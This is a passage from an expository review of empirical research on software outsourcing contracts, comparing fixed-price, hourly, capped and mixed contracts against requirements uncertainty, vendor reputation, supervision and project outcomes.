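The table lists each kind of uncertainty separately. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each correlation.

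| Kind of uncertainty | Samples centred on 2001 or earlier | Later samples |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements uncertainty | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.39), 4 samples | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20), 6 samples |
| Project size | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27), 12 samples | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25), 8 samples |
| Technological uncertainty | 0.17 (−0.06 to 0.40), 2 samples | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15), 3 samples |
| Organisational complexity | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21), 6 samples | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.07), 8 samples |
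| Technological complexity | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11), 10 samples | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13), 5 samples |

In the early samples, uncertain requirements had a stronger link with hourly contracts than anything else in the table. The overall average of 0.14 is lower because it includes weaker links, such as the one with technological complexity, so 0.23 is the more relevant figure for unclear requirements alone.

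But that figure comes from only four samples, and its range overlaps with the range for the later samples. The later samples are consistent with a correlation of zero, but also with one of 0.20, which is almost as high as the early average. So they don't show that uncertain requirements stopped mattering after 2001.

There is stronger evidence that uncertainty never decided the type of contract. Even at 0.39, the top of the early range, about three in ten projects with uncertain requirements would still have a fixed price, assuming that half of all projects had uncertain requirements and half of all projects were billed hourly. De Beers and Atos agreed on a price when they had only a broad outline of the requirements, which was unwise but perhaps not unusual.

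Results also varied more between samples than chance would explain. The predicted link had significant support in half of the early samples and three of the ten later ones. Some other feature of the clients, vendors or projects evidently affects how strongly uncertainty influences the type of contract.

### Why the link may have weakened

Dongus and colleagues think that the market for IT services matured. They cite surveys in which the share of respondents who considered these services highly standardised rose from 42% in 2007 to 71% in 2011–12. If most projects are routine, their uncertainty varies less, and any effect it has is harder to detect. Clients can also compare vendors more easily and learn what the work should cost. The choice of contract matters less to a client that can recognise slack work under hourly payment and inflated quotes for changes under a fixed price.

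This is plausible for services such as running a client's computers, which the meta-analysis also covers, but less convincing for custom software. A bank may know what a month of technical support should cost but not know how many loan applications its new system should flag.

Dongus and colleagues also did not measure how standardised the work was in each sample. They used only the date, with 2001 as the turning point, which they took from a study of software that clients rent over the internet. Any other change at about that time, such as the spread of agile development after 2001, could have produced the same result. If clients with uncertain requirements fixed a price for each time-box, researchers would have recorded their contracts as fixed-price, and the link between uncertainty and hourly payment would look weaker.

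The later correlations may also be low partly because the later studies measured uncertainty poorly. Researchers probably measure uncertainty more carefully when it is their main subject, and only eight of the 29 studies set out to test whether it affects the type of contract. Seven of these used early data, and six of the seven supported the prediction. The eighth used later data and had mixed results. Most of the other studies recorded uncertainty and the type of contract while investigating something else. Dongus and colleagues suggest that later researchers took the link for granted and overlooked evidence against it in their own data.

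Many studies also sort every contract into one of two types. If a bank responds to uncertain requirements by signing a mixed contract, and a study omits it or counts it as fixed-price, the study's results won't show that response. Fink and colleagues explained more of the variation in the bank's 270 contracts when they included mixed and capped contracts as separate types. The parties can also respond to uncertainty through a contract's terms, for example by adding a procedure for changes. Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Finkelstein (2016), in *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs*, treat contract design as a way to balance the costs that arise before and after signing.

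For custom software, weak measures seem a more likely explanation than standardised services. To settle this, researchers would need to ask the same questions about requirements in early and late projects.

### Who supervises the programmers

In *The contract-type choice for short-term software development outsourcing*, Gaebert and Kautz (2021) argue that the results are also mixed because earlier researchers grouped different kinds of work together. For example, the 93 projects at the Indian vendor included both recurring maintenance and one-off development. A client and vendor that expect to work together for years can leave more to settle later than two companies working together on a single project.

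Gaebert and Kautz therefore studied only one-off development projects. They examined 468 contracts between a German software vendor and 77 clients, for projects from 1996 to 2018. They used the location of the project office as a sign of who supervised the vendor's programmers. If the office was at the client's premises, the programmers worked there and reported to the client's project manager. If it was at the vendor's, the vendor's manager directed them and the client received reports. In some projects, the two sides shared supervision.

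Contracts were mostly time-and-materials when the client supervised the programmers and mostly fixed-price when the vendor did. Gaebert and Kautz explain this by what each side can see and control. A client that watches the programmers every day can tell whether they are working and can stop the project if they aren't, so it can safely pay by the hour. The vendor would be rash to promise a fixed price in that case, because it can't control the cost of staff who take instructions from the client. When the programmers work at the vendor's office, the client sees little except the results and prefers to pay for those.

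*A Knowledge-Based Perspective on Contract Choice in Application Outsourcing* makes the related argument that the type of contract determines whether the client or the vendor is mainly responsible for coordinating the work. A client with vague requirements but no capable project manager might then do better to leave coordination to the vendor under a fixed price, even if it has to pay for changes.

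The German data can't show whether hourly payment or on-site work came first. A client may bring the programmers into its office because it is paying by the hour and wants to supervise them. The two sides may also decide on payment and location in the same meeting. Gaebert and Kautz compared project characteristics two at a time, so they could not separate the effect of supervision from the effects of other differences between the projects.

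They also did not measure requirements uncertainty, so their results don't rule it out as a cause. Suppose a bank can't say how its loan system should treat unusual cases. It might bring programmers into its office so they can ask the loan officers, and pay them by the hour because their tasks change every week. The uncertain requirements would then have led to the supervision that explains the contract.

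Most of the 468 contracts contained no written terms about supervision. Gaebert and Kautz attribute this to vendors supervising their own staff by default. They asked the managers responsible where each project office had been. Researchers who rely on the text of contracts, as Fink and Lichtenstein did, would miss this information. Only three of the projects ended in court. All three had fixed prices, but three cases are too few to show that fixed prices cause more disputes.

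In *Reliable Customers and Credible Fixed-Price Contracts for Software Development Projects*, Gaebert argues from one supplier's contracts that a fixed price can suit projects with changing requirements if the client is reliable, and that sophisticated contract terms don't have the same benefit. This fits the break-even example, in which a fixed price stays cheaper through many changes if the two sides can agree on each one without much haggling.

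## Whether trust in the vendor decides the type of contract

Two clients with equally uncertain requirements may sign different contracts because one trusts its vendor and the other doesn't. Some economists therefore explain hourly payment by the vendor's reputation. They argue that clients know vendors paid by the hour may slack off, and agree to hourly contracts only with vendors they expect to behave well.

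Studies of real contracts partly support the idea that trust decides the type of contract. Vendors that have done more work for a client in the past are more often paid by the hour. But at the one bank with detailed records, trust had more to do with how strict a contract was than with whether its price was fixed. A client may also trust a vendor to behave well under a fixed price.

### When nobody can prove who caused an overrun

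A project can overrun because the vendor assigned weak programmers, because the client kept changing its mind, or for both reasons. Each side can then blame the other. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, points out that when a contract has gaps or information is imperfect, it isn't always clear whether anyone breached it, or who did. A judge sorted out the blame between De Beers and Atos, but only in 2010, two years after their project collapsed.

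If courts could quickly and cheaply determine who caused an overrun, a contract could make that party pay for it. Since they can't, the parties have to agree in advance who pays, whatever the cause. Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, teaching material from MIT, that a fixed price protects the client from a careless vendor but leaves the vendor with all the risk and gives the client a reason to misbehave. Vendors would therefore rather work by the hour, but clients won't agree to that unless the vendor has a good reputation.

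Suppose a vendor estimates 1,000 days of work at $1,000 a day. A careful vendor would really need 1,100 days and a careless one 1,400. Either would accept a fixed price of $1.2 million. If h is the chance that the vendor is careful, hourly payment costs the client on average, in millions of dollars,

1.1h + 1.4(1 − h) = 1.4 − 0.3h.

This is less than $1.2 million only if h is above two-thirds. The requirements are the same throughout the example, so the client's choice depends entirely on its opinion of the vendor.

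The client also needs a reason to believe that a vendor with a good record won't start cheating. Olken uses a model by the economist Jean Tirole in which the prospect of future business gives the vendor a reason to stay honest. Suppose a vendor earns $200,000 on an honest project and could take another $300,000 by billing for hours nobody worked. Let q be the chance that the client has another project for the vendor after each one, and x the chance that the client notices the false hours and never hires the vendor again. Over the whole relationship, the vendor earns an average of $200,000/(1 − q) by working honestly and $500,000/(1 − q(1 − x)) by cheating every time.

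If the client always notices dishonesty, the vendor does better by being honest as long as q is at least 60%. If the client notices only half the time, q has to be at least 75%. A client with only one project to offer can't rely on this threat unless it can damage the vendor's reputation with other clients.

In this account, a new vendor accepts fixed prices at first, and may lose money on them, because it needs a track record before anyone will pay it by the hour.

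### 230 projects in India

Banerjee and Duflo (2000) tested this view in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, using data on 230 projects by 125 Indian custom software firms. Duflo's doctoral thesis, *Essays in empirical development economics* (1999), describes collecting the data for this purpose. Chief executives, senior staff and project managers at the vendors supplied the information, so the figures on who caused an overrun reflect only the vendors' side.

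Banerjee and Duflo used four signs of reputation:

- whether the vendor was a young firm
- whether it had worked for the client before
- whether it had an ISO certificate, which states that its procedures meet an international standard
- whether the client was its own parent company

Age belongs on the list because bad vendors tend to go out of business when they can't get a second contract, so older firms should include fewer careless ones. If half of all new vendors are careful, and each year 10% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones close, then 68% of those still in business after three years are careful. In the earlier example, that would be just enough for a client to risk hourly payment.

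Banerjee and Duflo ranked the contracts from fixed-price through mixed to time-and-materials, and estimated how each sign of reputation moved a project along this scale, controlling for other characteristics of the project, client and vendor. In the results that Olken reproduces, only two of the four signs had a statistically significant effect. One moved projects towards fixed prices, which the model predicts for youth, and the other towards hourly payment, which it predicts for the other three signs.

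Both effects were large. In the whole sample, 58% of contracts were fixed-price and 15% were hourly. From that baseline, the first effect (a coefficient of −0.69) would raise the chance of a fixed-price contract to about 81%. The second (0.87) would lower it from 58% to about 25% and raise the chance of an hourly contract to about 43%.

The signed contract didn't fully determine who paid for an overrun. Banerjee and Duflo found that the outcome after renegotiation also varied with the vendor's reputation. Olken shows five significant estimates of the difference in the vendor's share of an overrun, and four are between 15 and 25 percentage points, or $45,000 to $75,000 on a $300,000 overrun. A client and vendor that expect to work together again apparently reach a compromise that the contract doesn't require. Rathinam found something similar in the smaller Indian survey, whose respondents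 reported frequent revisions but no disputes.

Reputation may matter more in India than elsewhere, because Indian courts are slow. Olken cites a World Bank ranking from about 2008 that placed India among the ten countries where contracts are hardest to enforce. A client in Germany or Britain has a better chance of recovering its money in court, so it has less need to rely on a vendor's reputation.

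### Reputation or ability

Trust is only one possible explanation for the link between a firm's age and hourly contracts. An old firm may also be good at its work and need fewer hours than its competitors, so a client can afford to pay it by the hour without thinking it especially honest. Or it may have enough work to turn down fixed-price contracts.

Rathinam tries to separate ability from good conduct by treating quality certificates as a sign of ability, and age and earlier dealings as signs of good conduct. This makes sense for certificates, since an auditor can check a vendor's procedures but not whether it will overcharge in future. It is less convincing for earlier dealings, because a client that has worked with a vendor before has learned how good its programmers are as well as whether it bills honestly.

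If older or more familiar vendors were simply better at the work, their projects should overrun by less. In Olken's tables, no sign of reputation is marked as having a significant effect on total overruns or on the part due to the vendor. This favours the reputation view only slightly, because two of the twelve estimates are fairly large and the better vendors may have taken on harder projects, which would hide their advantage.

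Work for a parent company is the least useful of the four signs. The parent owns the vendor, so any money it overpays stays in the same group, and it can replace managers who waste its money. The parent therefore risks little with an hourly contract, even if outsiders think badly of the vendor.

The role of repeat business is harder to attribute to familiarity alone. Knowing the client's systems might help a vendor estimate its costs and so make it more willing to offer a fixed price, but the reputation view predicts the opposite. However, Dongus's vendor rated projects for earlier clients as no less risky than projects for new ones, so familiarity may not make costs much easier to predict.

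### The capped contract as a compromise

A client that is unsure of its vendor can pay by the hour up to a set maximum. In a 2004 study of 394 IT services contracts, Kalnins and Mayer explained when this should be attractive. Fink and colleagues summarise the argument, which has three parts.

The first concerns how well the parties can predict the cost. A cap suits projects whose cost they can predict roughly. If they can predict it closely, they may as well fix the price, and if they have no idea, they can't choose a sensible maximum. While costs are below the cap, the vendor is sure of a profit and can make changes without renegotiating. As costs approach the cap, the vendor has more reason to keep them down.

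Kalnins and Mayer also expected clients to prefer a capped contract to a fixed price when quality is moderately expensive to check, because a vendor has less reason to skimp under a cap, at least until its charges near the maximum.

Finally, they argued that a cap should suit a client and vendor that have not yet built a relationship, because it limits what a dishonest vendor can take. If a job needs 1,000 days of work costing $1 million and the cap is $1.1 million, the vendor can pad its bill by at most $100,000. Once the client has seen a few honest invoices, it can drop the cap and no longer has to work out a maximum.

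The evidence that trust in the vendor decides the type of contract is mixed. *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement* (Shi and Susarla, 2009) reports that Kalnins and Mayer found cost-plus contracts, which work much like hourly ones, were more likely when the client and vendor had more past dealings. That fits the general view that trust leads to looser contracts. But Fink and colleagues note that Kalnins and Mayer did not confirm their more specific prediction that clients use caps to protect themselves from vendors they don't know.

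### Five types of contract at one bank

Fink and colleagues could test that prediction because the bank's 270 contracts included capped contracts and fixed-price contracts without a change clause. For each contract, they added up the price of everything the vendor had already sold the bank since January 2000. They also recorded whether the vendor was local, reasoning that a local firm would be reluctant to cheat one of the largest clients in its home market.

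| Type of contract | Number | Share of contracts | Average price | Vendor's average earlier business with the bank | Local vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no change clause | 42 | 16% | $170,000 | $0.4 million | 33% |
| Fixed price with a change clause | 139 | 51% | $284,000 | $4.6 million | 86% |
| Mixed | 32 | 12% | $632,000 | $5.8 million | 94% |
| Capped time-and-materials | 14 | 5% | $321,000 | $3.7 million | 93% |
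| Open time-and-materials | 43 | 16% | $324,000 | $7.1 million | 86% |

The bank used stricter versions of its contracts with vendors it knew less well. Vendors with the strictest fixed-price contracts had done about a tenth as much earlier business with the bank as those with standard fixed-price contracts. Vendors with capped contracts had done about half as much as those with open ones.

If the contracts are treated as independent, the gap between the two fixed-price groups is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between the capped and open contracts is less certain, because there were only 14 capped contracts and vendors differed so much in their earlier business that chance could have produced a gap of this size.

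The measure of earlier business is also flawed because it starts in January 2000. A vendor that had worked for the bank throughout the 1990s would count as new if it signed a contract that February. If the bank used strict contracts more often in 2000 than in 2003 for some unrelated reason, it would seem to be using them for unfamiliar vendors.

Fink and colleagues then ranked the five types from the strictest fixed price to open time and materials, and tested several influences at once. The bank tended to have looser contracts with vendors it had done more business with, even after they accounted for the project's price, length and number of intermediate deliverables. In their simplest model, the project's price had about twice the effect of earlier business. All five measures together explained only about 27% of the variation in contract type at this bank.

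The result for earlier business depended on how the researchers grouped the contracts. With all five types kept separate, it was significant in every version of the analysis. When they combined the two fixed-price types into one and the two hourly types into another, leaving three types, it was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. When they compared fixed-price contracts with all the others, it was significant in two of three versions.

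So trust most clearly affected whether the bank chose a stricter or looser version of the same contract. The project's price, which Fink and colleagues used as a proxy for its size and uncertainty, had a strong effect however they sorted the contracts. A manager at the bank with a large, vague project would probably have preferred to pay any vendor by the hour, but asked for a cap if the vendor was new. Banerjee and Duflo give trust a larger role, though the Indian vendors they studied may have differed more in honesty than the firms a leading bank would hire.

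The bank's records also cast some doubt on age as a sign of reputation, because a vendor's age made no detectable difference to its contracts. Vendors with more employees did get looser terms. A large vendor may be more trustworthy because it has more to lose. It may also be better able to insist on hourly payment, which Gopal and colleagues found more profitable for the vendor.

Another possible explanation for the strictest contracts is that they covered jobs that were easy to specify. They were the smallest and shortest on average, and two-thirds of them went to foreign vendors. Fink and colleagues give the example of an electronic archive, which is easier to specify than a process for approving loans. Foreign vendors may have won mainly jobs of this kind, where the bank didn't need a change clause because it didn't expect changes. Fink and colleagues allowed for price and duration, but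 those only roughly indicate how easy a job is to specify.

Their own explanation is that a change clause exposes the client to abuse, because it can't set a fair price in advance for an unknown change. The client relies on an unwritten understanding that the vendor will charge its costs and a reasonable markup. A client that doubts this is safer leaving the clause out and settling everything before signing. Even an ordinary fixed-price contract therefore requires some trust.

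### When the client can watch the work

*An Empirical Study of Online Software Outsourcing* (Lin, Viswanathan and Agarwal, 2010) found that a good reputation helped vendors more when they bid for fixed-price work than when they bid for hourly work. The opposite would be expected if clients accepted hourly payment only from vendors they trust. The study covered a website where more than 120,000 clients had posted small programming jobs, mostly worth $150 to $300. After each job, the client and the programmer could rate each other from 1 to 10, and later clients could see the ratings.

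Until September 2009, every job on the site had a fixed price. The client paid the site, which released the money to the programmer once the client accepted the program. The site then introduced hourly jobs, in which the programmer promised no particular result and the client could stop at any time. Lin and colleagues could see every bid, including the losing ones, so they could test what made a client choose one programmer over another.

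Good ratings helped programmers win fixed-price jobs but had no significant effect on who won hourly ones. Certificates didn't help with either type of job, which is unsurprising because programmers could retake the online exams until they passed.

Lin and colleagues had expected ratings to matter less for hourly jobs because the site required programmers to run software that recorded screenshots, random samples of keystrokes and webcam pictures while they worked. A client that suspected a programmer of inflating the hours could take these records to the site's arbitrator. A client could also dismiss a bad programmer after an hour or two, whereas with a fixed-price job it might have to wait until the deadline to find out that it had chosen badly.

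The result therefore fits a modified version of the reputation view, in which a client needs to trust an hourly vendor only if the client can't see what the vendor is doing. In the earlier formula, the software raises x, the chance that the client notices false hours. The pattern was similar offline in Gaebert and Kautz's German contracts, where clients mostly paid by the hour when they supervised the programmers themselves.

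This evidence has limits as a guide to larger contracts. A client that loses $200 on a bad programmer can accept the loss and hire another, but one that loses four months on a loan-approval system can't. Screenshots also show only that somebody was typing, not that the work was needed. Hourly jobs had existed for only about a year when Lin and colleagues did their study, so they may have had too few of them to detect a modest effect of ratings.

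They also looked at who won a job after the client had chosen how to pay, not at which kind of contract a client would offer a given vendor. The reputation view would still hold for a client who paid a familiar programmer by the hour without looking at the ratings.

### What clients trust vendors to do

A dishonest vendor can pad its hours under a cost-plus contract and overcharge for changes under a fixed-price one. Shi and Susarla argue that clients therefore care about two reputations. A reputation for keeping costs down makes a cost-plus contract safer, while a reputation for bargaining fairly over changes makes a fixed price safer.

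Their model shows how a vendor might exploit changes. Suppose a change would cost the vendor $1 million to make, and would cost the best alternative vendor $2 million because it doesn't know the system. If the client and vendor bargain as equals, they agree on the midpoint, $1.5 million. But the vendor could write the system so obscurely, or share so little of what it knows, that an outsider would need $3 million. The agreed price would then rise to $2 million, although the change is no harder for the vendor to make, so the vendor can gain half a dollar for every dollar it adds to its rivals' costs.

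A client that expects to keep buying can discourage this by paying a fair price for each change as long as the vendor behaves, and going back to strict bargaining if the vendor doesn't. This understanding lets the two sides sign a fixed-price contract with a less complete specification, because the client is less afraid of needing changes.

Shi and Susarla tested their model on 149 IT outsourcing contracts that US-listed companies had disclosed to the financial regulator. The contracts were large, with a median length of four years. Shi and Susarla treated an amicable amendment to an earlier contract between the same two companies as a sign that the vendor bargained fairly. They treated the client's public praise for the vendor's savings on an earlier contract as a sign of cost-cutting.

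Shi and Susarla found that vendors with a reputation for fair bargaining were more likely to get fixed-price contracts, while those with a reputation for cutting costs were more likely to get cost-plus ones. They also confirmed that a longer history of dealings generally makes cost-plus more likely, which agrees with Banerjee and Duflo. However, the finding about fair bargaining does not fit a simple rule that clients pay trusted vendors by the hour.

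Both measures of reputation could partly reflect the type of contract a client and vendor used before. Companies with a fixed-price contract have to amend it whenever something changes, but under cost-plus they can often just do the work. A client is also more likely to praise a vendor's savings when they lower the client's bill, as they do under cost-plus. Companies that repeat their last type of contract would therefore produce the same results, even if reputation played no part in their decision. The contracts also cover IT services in general, so some may have involved little custom programming.

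If the model is right, it helps to explain why uncertain requirements are only weakly linked to hourly payment. Shi and Susarla found that a project's complexity affected the type of contract less when the two companies could expect to work together again. A client with vague requirements can sign a fixed-price contract and settle the details later if it trusts the vendor to price changes fairly. A client with equally vague requirements and an unfamiliar vendor may find a fixed price too risky, because every gap in the specification gives the vendor a chance to overcharge. Researchers who sampled both clients without recording how well they knew their vendors would find only a weak effect of uncertainty, even if uncertainty had decided the second client's contract.

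## Which contracts produce better software

Clients pay by the hour more often when a project is large or when they have worked with the vendor before, so hourly and fixed-price contracts tend to cover different work, which makes their results hard to compare. Suppose 100 projects are easy and 100 are hard, and 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones succeed under either contract. If clients fix the price of 75 easy projects and 25 hard ones and pay by the hour for the rest, 70% of the fixed-price projects succeed, compared with 50% of the hourly ones, even though the type of contract made no difference.

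The bias can also make hourly contracts look better than they are, since clients may reserve them for their best vendors. Researchers can adjust for a project's size, but they seldom know how vague its requirements were or how good its programmers were. They also define a better result differently. A system can have few faults and come in on budget but be of little use to the client.

### Quality and profit at Indian vendors

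The main evidence that fixed prices improve quality comes from 100 projects completed by a leading Indian vendor. *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010) argues that a vendor works more efficiently and assigns its better-trained staff when it bears the risk of overruns. The results supported this view, and higher quality was associated with higher profit only under fixed prices.

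The link with profit makes sense because somebody has to pay for correcting mistakes. If a vendor charges $1,000 a day and its costs are $800 a day, 50 days of corrections cost it $40,000 under a fixed price but earn it $10,000 under an hourly contract that lets it bill for them.

The staffing explanation is less encouraging for clients as a group, because if the vendor moves its best programmers to fixed-price projects, its hourly clients get weaker ones. One client can gain by fixing its price, but if every client did so, the vendor would have no hourly projects to take better programmers from. Part of the difference in quality may therefore come from how the vendor divides the same staff among its clients.

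Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan studied 93 projects from a leading Indian vendor. They estimated one profit equation for fixed-price projects and another for hourly ones, and tried to correct for the fact that contract types were not assigned at random. They could then estimate what a project would have earned under the other type of contract.

Hourly contracts were more profitable on average in earlier research, but Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan found that the vendor would still prefer a fixed price for larger and longer projects with bigger teams. It would prefer hourly payment when programmers were likely to leave. They attribute the preference for fixed prices to the vendor knowing its own abilities better than the client does. Suppose a client agrees to pay $1 million for what it believes is 1,000 days of work, but the vendor has built something similar and needs only 800. The vendor makes a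 profit of $360,000 under the fixed price, compared with $160,000 by the hour. A fixed price can therefore be more profitable for an able vendor without giving the client better software.

Good relations between client and vendor also affect quality, but perhaps only under time-and-materials contracts. Gopal and Koka, in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, studied 105 projects by an Indian vendor. Projects in which the two sides relied more on trust, flexibility and give-and-take, in addition to the contract, tended to have higher quality only under time and materials, and higher vendor profit only under fixed prices. The benefit went to whichever side bore more of the risk. A client that pays by the hour therefore has a strong reason to look after the relationship, and anyone who compares contracts without considering it may blame hourly payment for the effects of a bad relationship.

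### A field experiment with 16 projects

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by assigning contract types at random. Jørgensen and Grov (2021) did this with freelance developers in *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types*. They invited 57 developers with relevant experience and good ratings from earlier clients to complete a two-hour programming task, and 36 did it acceptably. They then randomly assigned these 36 to bid either an hourly rate or a fixed price, and stratified the assignment by first dividing the developers into groups so that both sides would get a similar mix. They accepted eight bids of each kind and followed the 16 projects to the end.

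The hourly projects seem to have cost less, but Jørgensen and Grov found no improvement in how the developers worked or in the software they produced. Their comparison deserves more weight than the others because neither the client's doubts about a project nor the developer's bargaining power determined the type of contract.

Hourly contracts may cost less, even if they encourage some slack, because a fixed price includes a risk premium. A freelancer who expects a job to take 100 hours might quote for 130 to cover the risk of overruns. Another who charges by the hour at the same rate could waste 29 hours on the job and still be cheaper. Freelancers also depend on ratings, which gives them a reason not to waste that many.

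With eight projects on each side, the experiment could miss a large difference in quality. If six of the eight hourly projects had produced good software and only two of the fixed-price ones had, the difference would still not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The finding about quality therefore doesn't show that the two types of contract produce equally good software.

The finding about cost is also uncertain, because developers differ so much. Jørgensen's *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing* describes an earlier experiment in which six vendors built the same small system from the same 11-page specification, each at its own fixed price. They charged between $412 and $5,684 and took between 29 and 527 hours, although previous clients had rated all six at least 9.65 out of 10. If prices in the later experiment varied as widely, the hourly projects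 would have had to cost about a third as much as the others for the difference to be significant.

The two-hour task may have reduced the variation by removing the weakest developers. But among the developers chosen, performance on the task was a poor predictor of performance on the project. Also, 36 developers were randomly assigned to the two groups but only 16 got the work, so the groups may have become less alike when Jørgensen and Grov chose between the bids.

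A client can conclude at most that hourly payment doesn't have to cost more for a small job with a carefully chosen freelancer. The experiment can't show what happens when a loan-approval system takes a year to build and its requirements change in the seventh month.

The six vendors' results also suggest that the choice of vendor can matter more than the choice of contract. All six worked to the same specification at a fixed price and had to pass the same acceptance tests. Yet an outside programmer rated the readability of their code from good to very poor, and the vendors' own estimates for adding one more feature ranged from 2 hours to 54. The cheapest vendor also had the fewest errors and the most readable code. Jørgensen admits that a cautious client would probably have rejected its bid as suspiciously low.

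He also analysed 8,571 fixed-price projects from the same online marketplace. After he allowed for price and the vendor's record, clients that rehired a vendor had less than half the risk of failure of clients that tried a new one. Part of this difference must come from clients rehiring only vendors they liked, but a trial is how a client learns whether it likes a vendor.

### Ratings of 143,000 freelance jobs

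Hourly payment looks less favourable in a much larger sample of freelance work. Claussen, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Two to Tango?*, examined 143,435 jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for anything from office work to software. A third of the jobs were hourly. Among jobs from the same client, clients rated hourly ones 0.094 points lower on a five-point scale, and freelancers rated them 0.021 points lower.

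Clients gave an average rating of 4.83, so most were satisfied under both types of contract. Hourly jobs averaged about 0.09 points lower, which is equivalent to about one hourly job in eleven losing a whole point.

On Upwork, hourly payment comes with monitoring software much like that on the site Lin and colleagues studied, so the ratings can't separate the effect of payment from that of monitoring. Claussen and colleagues blame the monitoring. They argue that freelancers expect some of an employee's freedom and consideration, while clients think they are simply buying a service. Close monitoring exposes this disagreement and leaves both sides less happy. One freelancer complained of reprimands over "even the slightest 10 minutes".

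Vague jobs are another possible cause. A client that doesn't know what it wants may be more likely both to pay by the hour and to be disappointed. Claussen and colleagues controlled for the length of the job description, the number of skills required and the usual pay for that kind of work, but none of these measures vagueness well.

Their result doesn't contradict the field experiment. Clients rate a job against what they expected, and they may expect more from someone they can watch. The experiment compared costs and software directly, but it covered far fewer jobs, all of them programming.

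### What the client gets out of the system

Fixed-price contracts do worst in surveys that ask whether the client benefited from the software. *A Survey on the Characteristics of Projects with Success* (Jørgensen, 2016) asked 63 Norwegian software professionals about their last completed project. Fixed-price projects were less successful than others at delivering benefits to the client, and so were projects whose client had chosen the vendor mainly on price.

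He also found that finishing on time, on budget and with the specified functions was a poor guide to whether the client benefited. A fixed-price contract is meant to secure these three things, so a vendor can fulfil the contract completely while the client gains little.

Slides from Simula (2018), a Norwegian research laboratory, give results from another survey. The table shows the share of projects that respondents considered successful in each respect.

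| Successful in terms of | Fixed price | Hourly | "Agile" contract | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the client | 0% | 59% | 29% | 22% |
| Quality | 22% | 24% | 43% | 22% |
| Budget | 33% | 31% | 71% | 22% |
| Time | 11% | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Efficiency | 0% | 19% | 29% | 33% |

Hourly projects did much better than fixed-price ones on benefit to the client, but nearly the same on quality and budget. This fits the idea that hourly payment helps the client get the right system but doesn't make the programmers better at building it. The sample was probably tiny, though. All the fixed-price percentages are whole ninths, as they would be if the survey had covered nine such projects.

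A contract may affect the result only indirectly, through the habits that come with it. Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad (2017), in *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome*, treat the two kinds of effect separately. For example, a fixed price may tempt a client to take the lowest bid, or to insist on features that it no longer needs because it has already paid for them. A client that avoided both mistakes might escape much of the harm. Outside software, two studies from 1986 and 2010 found no clear direct link between a project's contract and its performance, according to *How do contract types and incentives matter to project performance?*

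Some target-cost contracts also set a maximum price. In the Simula survey, 90% of respondents agreed that a maximum made people concentrate more on the wording of the specification and less on what would help the client most, and 68% agreed that it gave the client more administrative work.

A later survey, *Practices connected to perceived client benefits of software projects* (Holgeid and Jørgensen, 2020), collected information on 147 projects from 83 professionals. Success in delivering benefits was associated with planning for those benefits, managing them during the project, putting new versions into use frequently, and checking afterwards whether the benefits had arrived. Holgeid and Jørgensen also asked about contracts, but they do not list contract type among their significant findings.

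All these surveys rely on people's opinions of their own projects. A manager who dislikes fixed prices may remember fixed-price projects as less useful. The surveys also don't solve the selection problem, since a client that cares about benefits may both manage those benefits well and prefer to pay by the hour.

### Daily contact with the client

Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund, in *The Relationship between Customer Collaboration and Software Project Overruns*, compared the estimated and actual hours of 18 projects at one Norwegian vendor in 2006. As they expected, the 11 projects with daily contact between client and vendor overran their estimates by less, an average of 9% compared with 55% for the other seven. The 55% figure comes from the paper's list of projects, while its summary gives 58%.

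On average, hourly projects overran by more than fixed-price ones, and target-price projects overran least. But the vendor had so few projects of each kind that a single bad project could greatly change an average. The next table, calculated from the published list, groups the projects by how often the client and vendor spoke.

| Contract | Average overrun, all projects | With daily contact | Without daily contact |
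|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 55% (4 projects) | 17% (3) | 170% (1) |
| Fixed price | 33% (5) | 17% (4) | 96% (1) |
| Target price | 10% (7) | 8% under (3) | 24% (4) |
| Other | 13% (2) | 0% (1) | 27% (1) |

Among projects with daily contact, hourly and fixed-price projects overran by the same amount. The overall difference in overruns between the two contract types comes entirely from two projects without daily contact, which had the worst overruns in the study.

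Projects with daily contact may have stayed on track for other reasons. The vendor knew the technology well in seven of the 11 projects with daily contact, but in only two of the seven without it. Projects that used familiar technology overran by 4% on average. Frequent contact can also result from the two sides getting on well. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund suggest that vendors may agree to a target price only when they know the technology, which would make target-price contracts look better than they are.

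An overrun in hours is also a poor measure of value for money, because a client on an hourly contract may have asked for more features and been glad to pay for them.

### Whether agile methods do better

Agile development has a better record than the waterfall method in several surveys. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund cite an earlier study in which projects using flexible methods typically overran by 1%, compared with 60% for sequential ones.

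Jørgensen's *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?* tested the common criticism that agile methods suit only small projects, using 101 usable answers from people at a seminar in Oslo in 2015. It counted a project as acceptable if it did at least acceptably on client benefit, cost and time. Among projects costing less than about €1 million, 72% of the agile ones and 60% of the non-agile ones were acceptable. Among larger projects, about 55% of the agile or partly agile ones were acceptable, but none of the nine non-agile ones were.

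If each respondent described a different project, a result this lopsided among the larger projects would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. A bigger problem is that respondents decided for themselves how agile their projects had been. Jørgensen warns that believers in agile methods may decide afterwards that a failed project wasn't truly agile. Clients also judged their projects more generously than vendors did, rating 66% acceptable compared with 46%.

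In a 2016 survey, agile projects did better overall than other projects, but those that couldn't change their features or didn't deliver frequently did worse than average. So an agile project whose contract fixes every feature at the start may lose the advantage the client hoped to gain from the method.

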